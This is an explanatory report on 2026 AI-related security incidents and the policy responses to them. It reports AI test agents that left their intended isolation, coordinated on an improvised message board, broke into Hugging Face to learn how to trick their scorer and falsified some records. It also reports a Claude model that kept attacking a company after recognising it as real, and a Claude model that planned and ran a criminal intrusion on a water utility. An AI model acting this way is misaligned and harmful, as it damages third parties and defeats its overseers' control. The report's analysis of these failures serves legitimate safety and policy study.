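Most of this account comes from Binance, which has some interest in describing its attackers as patient and ingenious. The thieves may also have used AI themselves, for example to prepare the interviews, and a victim would have trouble detecting that. Binance rebuilt systems and revoked credentials connected with the affected engineers, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. The company said that by 31 October it had replenished 98% of the affected assets. This protects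 customers but doesn't recover what was stolen, and few other victims could replace $6 billion in two days.

### The attempt on Monterrey's water utility

An intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, is the best-documented of the 2026 attacks on utilities, hospitals and food suppliers in which the use of AI has been established. It was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials, and Dragos, the industrial security company that Lee runs, examined more than 350 items related to the utility.

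Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intrusion in which Anthropic's Claude planned the attack and wrote and ran the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Claude wrote one program of 17,000 lines and kept revising it as parts failed. It also built the system for controlling hacked computers, which went from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

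The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about the network. Claude found a server that linked the offices to the industrial equipment, identified it as an important target, and ran an automated attempt to guess its password. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the systems that run the pumps and valves.

Dragos concluded that AI had made the attack faster but added no new methods, since the techniques were all publicly known. More worryingly, the attacker was looking for government records and came close to a city's water controls because an AI agent pointed them out. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems and no meaningful knowledge of them. Nobody knows who the attacker was, or whether they would have touched the equipment if the password had been easier to guess.

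Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, argues from the case that preventive measures are no longer enough and that utilities also need such monitoring. The advice may be right, but prevention seems to have worked in Monterrey, where the agent could not guess a password.

In August 2026, five US security, energy and environmental agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated programs against Siemens industrial controllers. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, noted that this had mostly been reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, said that such work is the first half of a damaging operation and that the rest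 takes little effort.

### The supermarket freezers

On 12 October 2026 Jérémy Béziaud, who manages an Intermarché supermarket in Normandy, arrived at work to find freezers heating at 40°C. He threw out €3,000 worth of food, according to *French Supermarket Hack Exposes Cyber Vulnerabilities in Retail* (Parker, Che and Meddings, 2026). The finance minister said about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets were affected. *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems* (Charlton and Durbin, 2026) quotes the minister as saying that the country's food supply was not at risk.

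Intermarché's chief executive estimated the nationwide losses at tens of millions of euros in one day. If all 700 stores had lost as much as Béziaud's, the total would have been only €2.1 million. His store had its equipment running again the same day, and others may have lost much more, but the estimate must also include losses other than spoiled food, such as lost sales or damaged equipment.

The hackers deliberately caused a common-cause failure, in which many stores were affected because they shared a component. France's cybersecurity agency said that hackers had compromised remote controls made by Danfoss and Copeland, and Danfoss said most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received security updates. On 2 November, shops in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden reported similar problems, including 15 Carrefour stores and 13 SuperValu stores, according to EconoTimes' *Suspected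 Cyberattacks Disrupt European Grocer Refrigeration as UK Warns of AI Risk* (2026).

No group has publicly claimed the French attack, and whether the attackers used AI is unconfirmed. Landymore (2026), in *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping*, thinks they probably did to some degree, because programmers use it everywhere. By that reasoning, almost every crime involving software would count as AI-enabled. In a laboratory test, AI helped reproduce known flaws in refrigeration controls in about 28 minutes, but EconoTimes says no evidence connects the test with the attacks. The test shows that AI could have helped, but hackers who knew the equipment could also have managed without it. In 2025, before the latest models existed, hackers cost the British grocer Co-op more than £200 million in sales.

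### Less skill, more targets, less time

AI changes this kind of crime partly by lowering the skill it takes. The Monterrey attacker needed little knowledge of industrial equipment, and the US agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build tools for attacking it. The extortionist's careful instructions suggest that skill still mattered in 2025. But in July 2026 the security company Sysdig described a ransomware attack that it said an AI agent had planned and carried out with no human directing it (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*).

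People still take part in these attacks, however. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, an analysis for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu found that a person at the keyboard carried out some parts of a later ransomware attack while an AI agent ran others. The attackers stole financial data from a group of UK schools in September, according to Coker's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026).

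An offender who delegates the technical work to AI can also attack more targets, but the work they still do themselves limits how many. Suppose one extortion takes 60 hours of breaking in and sorting data, and 20 hours of negotiating and moving the money. If AI cuts the 60 hours to six, the total falls from 80 hours to 26, so the offender can attack about three times as many victims, even though the technical work is ten times faster. Negotiating and moving the money then take up most of the offender's time, which is one reason for the police to concentrate on the people who launder ransoms.

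The third change concerns time. When a software maker publishes a fix, it also gives attackers a clue to the flaw, and they race to use it before everyone has installed the fix. Suppose 10,000 organisations use the software and half of those still exposed install the fix every *h* days. After *t* days, 10,000 × 0.5^(*t*/*h*) remain exposed:

| Time attackers need to build a working attack | Exposed if half install the fix every 7 days | Exposed if half install it every day |
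|---|---|---|
| 30 days | About 510 | Practically none |
| 7 days | 5,000 | About 80 |
| 1 day | About 9,060 | 5,000 |

If AI cuts the time attackers need from 30 days to one, the number of exposed organisations rises almost eighteenfold, even if they patch as quickly as before. To bring that number back to 510, organisations would have to patch 30 times as fast, with half of those still unpatched installing the fix about every five and a half hours. Most could not do that safely, since hurried patches have already broken systems at the NSA.

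### What current models can do

Evidence about the limits of AI hacking goes out of date within months. Dragos judged that AI offered attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, but its evidence came from models available up to February 2026. By September, tests showed that Claude could help hackers develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*). In October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported further research pointing the same way. Real plants may not give attackers the same conditions as a test, so these results are better evidence that AI is improving at such attacks than of how easily someone could stop a city's pumps.

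The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful AI model, in its June 2026 article *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. That doubt has since weakened, because Mythos had detected 23,000 potential vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects, according to a SecurityWeek report that Landymore links to. Many may turn out to be harmless or mistaken, but maintainers still have to check them.

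Counts of real attacks are less informative. In CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026), "linked" could cover anything from a ransom note that AI translated to a break-in that AI ran by itself, so the figure can't show how many attacks would have failed without AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a more precise claim, that criminals are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028.

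### The PHP flaws that did not cause a disaster

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. EconoTimes credited AI-assisted research with finding one, while The Next Web reported that researchers found both in audits using OpenAI's and Google's models. Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that criminals with AI would attack millions of sites before their owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

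By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. This showed that working attacks existed within five days, as people had feared, but SC Media UK found no reports of the mass exploitation they had also expected.

The public evidence doesn't show which of several possible reasons mattered most. Site owners may have patched unusually fast because of the alarm. Criminals may have lacked the people to negotiate with thousands of victims at once. Some may have broken in quietly and waited, as the Binance thieves did for months, in which case five days was too soon to tell. The case is still good evidence that a flaw in widely used software, plus AI, need not lead to disaster, but it is weaker evidence that the alarm was unnecessary, because the alarm may have prevented one.

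### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders have a large advantage because a single repair can protect every user of a program. If AI finds a flaw in a program that a million organisations use, the maker can fix it once and send out an update, while an attacker has to break into each organisation separately. Defenders can also study their own code and systems openly, and AI companies can give them the best tools first.

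Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations had about two months when nobody else could use such a model from Anthropic, and a longer period when the public had only the restricted version.

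Such a head start lasts only until someone offers similar abilities without restrictions, most likely through an open-weight model. According to The Next Web, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That is still far above the previous model's 33%. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, so anyone can now download the model.

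Anthropic could ban the extortionist of 2025 because the agent ran through its service. Moonshot can't see what someone asks a downloaded copy of its model or stop them from using it, and a determined user may be able to train some of the missing skill back in. But open-weight models also help defenders. A regional hospital that wasn't invited to join Project Glasswing can use one to check its own software without sending details of its weaknesses to another company.

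The argument that defenders will win holds only if they can fix the flaws AI finds. It is strong for web browsers and cloud services, which update themselves, but weak for the French freezer controls, because finding a flaw in a product that no longer receives updates helps only the attacker. It also has little bearing on guessed passwords and hijacked staff tools, which software updates would not fix. Utilities, hospitals and food suppliers keep equipment for decades and own a lot that nobody updates. In these organizations, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders over the next few years, even if it makes most new software safer.

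### Patching, recovery and access to the strongest models

Faster patching helps most with systems that face the internet. Equipment that nobody can patch has to come off the internet, as the US agencies advised for industrial controllers. Proctor points out that many owners don't know their controllers are exposed, because an outside supplier connected them. An organisation therefore needs a list of its devices and how each one connects before it can patch or disconnect them.

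Small utilities may not have anyone to draw up that list. Dozens of US water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions in August 2026, and *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes growing support for stricter oversight and more money. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky call for stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones, with federal support for both. Hands-on help seems the right emphasis for small utilities, since a rule that they patch within two days achieves little if their only technician has other duties.

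Backups protect against ransomware only if the attacker can't destroy them. Anthropic's report includes a simulated example of an AI-written summary of a break-in, which lists destroying backups among the things the stolen access would allow. Keeping a copy disconnected from the network prevents this. The organisation also needs copies that predate the break-in. If intruders spent three months inside and the oldest backup is 30 days old, restoring it may also restore their way in.

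Backups would not have helped the victims of the 2025 extortion, who still had their files but could no longer keep them secret. The best protection against such extortion is to reduce the amount of sensitive data held and to store the rest in separate places, so that one break-in doesn't expose it all. For example, attackers could not use old donors' records to blackmail a charity that had already deleted them.

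An organisation also needs to practise recovery, because even with backups it may not know how long restoring them will take. If a hospital has 300 servers and its staff can restore 15 a day, full recovery takes 20 days. Starting with the 30 servers that run prescriptions, laboratory results and admissions would bring those services back in two days, but staff can only plan that order if they have already worked out which servers depend on which. Attacks can seriously disrupt care whether or not the attacker used AI. In October 2026, a cybersecurity incident made the University of New Mexico's health system send ambulances to other hospitals and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026).

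Fallbacks worked better at some supermarkets. The French chain Coopérative U said that the attack reached 80 of its 2,000 stores and that most of them kept their refrigeration working. At Béziaud's store, a monitoring team noticed the wrong temperatures early in the morning. The stores could do this without knowing who the attackers were or whether they had used AI.

Restricting access to the strongest models is the only measure here aimed at AI itself. The extortionist's cover story shows why developers find it hard to rely on a model's refusals. A criminal and a genuine security tester make much the same requests, and the model has only the user's text to distinguish them. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of its newest model with fewer cybersecurity safeguards, only to organisations that apply for it, which lets the company check who they are. A thief could still take over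 an approved organisation's account, much as the Binance thieves took over the exchange's own tool. The restriction also gives defenders less time whenever a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, so organisations with early access have good reason to share their fixes quickly with those without it.

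## The Hugging Face break-in and how loss of control differs

Checking who may use a powerful AI model doesn't prevent attacks that nobody told the model to make. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to confine the agents to the test, and it took more than a week to discover the break-in. It was the first publicly known case of an autonomous agent system designing and carrying out such an attack, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

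### From an impossible task to a real company

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI system has to attack a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure what the models could do. None of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were probably impossible by the permitted method. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

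Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

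| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the affected service, which clears the message board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new one |
| 10–13 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 13–19 July | Agents go further into OpenAI's own research systems |
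| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing which model was responsible |
| 19–21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it discloses its part |

The agents ran code on 41 of the processes that handle Hugging Face users' datasets, copied four private code repositories and saw some internal data, according to *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026). OpenAI said its own customers' data and services were unaffected.

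*Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that Hugging Face inferred the agents were after the test's answers. However, Wijk and colleagues found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Most had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check their method. It did not, so the attack gained them nothing. Wijk and colleagues' account is probably more accurate, because they had access to the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what happened on its servers.

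In that reasoning, agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some declined to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Another hesitated, then went ahead after a different agent posted permission. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same research model, so this looks like a common-cause failure, in which a shared cause made hundreds of agents willing to attack.

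The investigation has limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken a small part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, though every falsification the investigators found was a small test. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of motives. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the work, adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

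### OpenAI's response and California's lawsuit

OpenAI isolated the research model and paused some of its training. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever it trains or tests them with tools. When an alert is among the most severe, staff are to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

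OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate probably benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. But it was already monitoring many training runs and most of its internal coding agents at the time, just not the tests. Monitoring also helps only if the alerts reach staff. Hugging Face's security software flagged the first signs as an attack but rated them too low to call out the staff on duty, according to *Deviant Machines*.

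In August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's allegations that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public, and that this makes it a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), a digest of press reports, adds that the suit also alleges unfair competition and seeks civil penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

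*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", which puts the blame on OpenAI's carelessness. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" for the world, which makes it a problem for the whole industry. Both can be right, since a company can neglect a danger that its competitors also face. Bonta also described the attack as one of 80 known incidents involving loss of control, but the press report behind that figure doesn't say what the others were, so we can't yet use it to estimate how often such incidents happen.

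### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems, with three organisations affected in total. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the access on.

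| Model | What it did | What happened when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data | It recognised that the system was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran | It considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

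Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began the review and found the first signs of the incidents. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred independently, a company that ran 1,000 tests with the same fault would have only about a 4% chance of seeing at least one. They were not independent, since four of the six came from one badly chosen scenario, but a smaller developer could still easily have the same fault and never find out.

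### Whether each was an accident, a crime or a loss of control

"Accident" fits Anthropic's incidents best. Nobody intended harm, and the models were mostly following their instructions in what they took to be a simulation. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, likewise attributes them to a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. They would be critical-system accidents only if one of the three organisations ran a critical system, and Anthropic has not said that any did. Treating the incidents as accidents suggests ordinary engineering fixes, such as checking for internet access before each test, telling the model which systems it may touch, and reading the logs as they arrive.

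Anthropic judges the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It has an interest in reaching that conclusion, and Opus 4.7's behaviour fits it poorly. The model kept attacking after recognising that its target was a real company, and correcting the network settings would not change that behaviour. It is encouraging that the newest model stopped, but Anthropic rightly warns against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases.

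On the evidence so far, neither company's incidents are AI-enabled crime as defined here, because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic chose the targets or knew of the attacks. Hacking another company is a felony when a person does it, but the law is unclear on whether OpenAI's agents count as an extension of the company, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that someone has to hack a website knowingly to be an offender.

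Treating the break-in as a crime would suggest responding with deterrence and better defences. Deterrence could make a company more careful, but the threat of prison is unlikely to deter an AI agent. Defences matter whether or not a break-in is a crime. Hugging Face had to shut out the intruders without knowing whether a criminal had sent them. The agents got in partly by using login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and a thief could have used the same credentials.

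OpenAI's case was a loss of control on the plainer definition, because the company could not reliably stop or correct the agents. It tried to correct the problem in early July by rebuilding the affected service, but the agents then set up a new message board. That was a failure to correct the agents, even if OpenAI could have ended the test runs at any time and had merely not noticed that it should. By contrast, Anthropic's first attempt to stop its tests worked.

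*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a stricter definition, close to that of Bengio and colleagues, which would exclude both cases. It finds evidence so far only of particular capabilities that could contribute to a full loss of control. Under either definition, addressing loss of control requires measures that the other two categories don't. Developers have to train models to stop when a task is impossible and build monitoring that works even if the agents interfere with it.

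### How the three classes compare

| | Critical-system accident | AI-enabled crime | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Error, breakdown or well-meant misuse | An offender's decision | A system acting against its operators' intentions |
| Past frequency | Few well-documented cases, with many probably unrecorded | Over 22,000 complaints to the FBI in 2025 that mention AI | One well-documented break-in, and a disputed count of others |
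| Warning time | From seconds to weeks | From one phone call to months | About six weeks of early signs before the Hugging Face break-in |
| Reversibility | Data often recoverable, injuries not | Money sometimes recoverable, leaked secrets not | The agents' access ended within days, but the worst cases would be permanent |
| Who responds | The operator, its suppliers and emergency services | Victims, banks and the police | The developer, if it notices, and whoever the system attacks |
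| Learning by trial | Yes, if the trial is small | Partly, because criminals adapt | Only from cases that people can still stop |

AI-enabled crime is far more frequent than loss of control, which is a reason to prioritise work on crime. But past frequency is a weaker guide to the risk of loss of control, because few companies ran large numbers of highly capable agents before 2026.

OpenAI had about six weeks of warning before the break-in because the agents' early messages were on its own servers and their reasoning was in plain language. Agents that hid their activity better would give less warning. Some of the agents in July were already experimenting with false records, a kind of concealment that isn't present when a chlorine sensor drifts.

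The developer's central role in the response is also unusual. A water company can usually tell when its supply has failed, and a fraud victim can go to the police, but only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, and outside investigators needed the company's permission to study it. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Governments that wanted to check a developer's account would need their own technical staff and access.

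Researchers can study some parts of a loss of control through experiments. In a controlled test, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reproduced the first step of the July incident, in which agents that could not finish a task asked for help on a channel nobody had assigned to them. When the researchers changed one line of the set-up to offer a harmless alternative, none of 70 agents asked for help on such a channel. The true rate could still be as high as about 4%, or 400 in every 10,000 agents, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. Small trials can show which conditions matter, but they can miss behaviour that appears only when many agents run together.

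### Urgency and consequence

The World Internet Conference's scales of urgency and consequences give four combinations, each with its own recommended response. The examples here are one way of filling the cells:

| Urgency | Potential consequences | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Limited | The fake video call at Arup | Respond quickly and warn others |
| Low | Wide | UK banks' growing reliance on outside AI suppliers | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |
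| High | Wide and hard to reverse | The Hugging Face break-in | Test before deployment and keep the means to intervene |
| Low | Limited | The interruption to Amazon's cost-reporting tool | Manage routinely and review from time to time |

The Hugging Face case is the hardest to place. Its damage was modest, so it belongs in the third row only because of what similar agents might do elsewhere. Anyone who imagines a bad enough outcome could move almost any case there, and the scheme has no numerical thresholds to prevent this. Cases also move as circumstances change. Reliance on a few suppliers, for example, builds up slowly but becomes urgent when one of them fails.

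The scheme is still useful because it separates the kind of response from the amount of effort. A government that spends most of its money on fighting fraud can also require developers to isolate and monitor their tests, which costs it little.

### Resilience, prevention or both

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks. They expect AI to behave like earlier technologies rather than like a humanlike adversary, and argue that if they are right, drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would do harm. For example, a rule that let only two companies run the strongest models would make those models easier to monitor but would also leave more banks and utilities dependent on the same two suppliers.

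*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that "normal" was not meant to make adaptation sound easy. Resilience means reacting quickly to effects that nobody foresaw, instead of relying on predictions or trying to prevent all harm. Hugging Face did some of this when it cut off attackers it could not identify.

*AI is not normal technology* replies that the essay infers too much from gradual change, since AI's effects may arrive slowly at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. The reply still accepts that the policy advice may be correct, because defences must keep up with unusually capable attackers.

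Those who want loss of control prevented in advance argue that people might be unable to recover from it. People learn from plane crashes because they can ground the fleet and investigate. If an AI system could permanently stop people from correcting it, nobody could apply the lesson from the first failure. If each new generation of models had a 2% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one over 20 generations would be about 33%, and skill at recovery would not reduce it. Halving the risk in each generation to 1% would lower the overall chance to about 18%.

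An investigator of the July incident, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The incident supports this view only in part, because it showed agents cooperating against their operators' wishes but also showed that people could stop them, investigate and change their methods. The 2% in the example is invented, and survey estimates such as the Delphi panel's are too uncertain to replace it.

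A third group thinks separating short-term from long-term risks is misleading. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them, and recommends addressing them together. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI could make other existential dangers worse. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which draws on criminology, breaks the risk into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. Capability and evasion matter just as much when a criminal supplies the motive.

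The July incident is good evidence for this group's view. Narrow permissions, fewer exposed credentials and a prompt response to alerts would have helped against the agents, and they also help against thieves and faulty software. But some measures address only one of these risks, such as calling back to confirm a large payment, which helps against fraud, or training a model to give up on impossible tasks, which helps against runaway agents.

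The two sides disagree less in practice than their labels suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures, and isolating a dangerous test is not drastic. It is harder to agree on more drastic measures, such as halting the development of stronger models or restricting who may have them. Their value depends heavily on whether a failure that can't be corrected is a real possibility. If it is, resilience cannot substitute for prevention.

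### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views fell into two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Those in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The first group tended to know less about safety research and to want more advanced AI sooner.

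For instance, 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% were at least fairly familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, including staying switched on.

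Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried may also be more likely to study the subject. Field asked participants to read one of four short texts, three of which warned about advanced technology, and found no clear change in their views. But only 87 people reached this part, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

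The sample is also small and partly self-selected. Field emailed 1,090 people, about 10% responded, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in which Field took part. The clusters are not opposing camps. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought those risks overstated, so at least about a fifth must have held both views. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated but still worth some researchers' time.

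### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as fraud and discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

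People were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it without making them less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the fear that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, which assumes that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens in institutions, because they did not measure funding, expertise or regulators' attention. These resources are more limited than worry. A legislative committee with time for one hearing on AI has to choose a subject, even if its members are equally concerned about cloned voices and runaway agents. Researchers could examine this by comparing budgets, hearings and staffing before and after July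 2026. Some of the effort would be hard to assign to either risk, since the security staff who watch for runaway agents can also catch human intruders.

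## Incident reporting laws and emergency planning

OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, but it is unclear whether any law required it to tell a government. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that make AI companies report some serious incidents, but those laws would not cover most of the accidents and crimes described so far. Governments must also be able to act on the reports they receive, and few have planned for that.

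### What each law requires

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or keep a water supply safe. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply instead to developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. California counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 calculations.

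| | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| What they report | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Death or injury from loss of control or tampering with a model; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Broadly the same as California |
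| To whom | National market surveillance authorities or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Time limit | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

The time limit for reporting an incident starts at different points under different laws. In the EU, it starts when the provider (or in some cases the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. In California it starts at discovery, and in New York when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's agents first got into Hugging Face on 10 July, and OpenAI had traced the attack to them by 21 July. A 72-hour limit starting that day would have expired on 24 July and a 15-day limit on 5 August. OpenAI had gone public before either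 date, so better monitoring would have gained more time than a shorter deadline.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate after reporting an incident, and to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings. The rule on alterations guards against a real danger, since OpenAI had cleared the agents' message board when it rebuilt a service after an outage.

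### Why Article 73 has begun but covers little

The EU AI Act's incident reporting rule, Article 73, took effect on 2 August 2026, although the EU had postponed much of the Act in July. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, delays the sections that classify high-risk systems and set the main obligations for them, but not Article 73. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the delayed rules will start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said it made the amendments because technical standards and national arrangements were late.

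The reporting duty will probably apply to few systems until December 2027, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Even after those rules begin, the Act will cover high-risk systems that were already on the market only if their design changes significantly from then on.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of technology laws, instead lists the duty as applicable since August to AI in some regulated products, including medical devices. Under either interpretation, a device maker whose AI injured a patient would be wise to report it. Official guidance that could settle the question was due by August 2025, but the European Commission did not publish a draft until late September of that year, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious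 AI incidents* (2025).

### A stalled fleet, a cloned voice and an escaped agent

The table takes three events from earlier sections and assumes that each law is fully in force where the event happens:

| Event | EU | California and New York | Who would hear of it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis stall in a power cut | Not reportable | Not reportable | The vehicle regulator, where it has its own rules |
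| A cloned voice tricks a company into paying | Not reportable | Not reportable | The police and the bank, if the victim tells them |
| Agents leave a test and break into another company | Not under Article 73, but possibly under a separate duty | Arguable | The company they broke into, if it notices |

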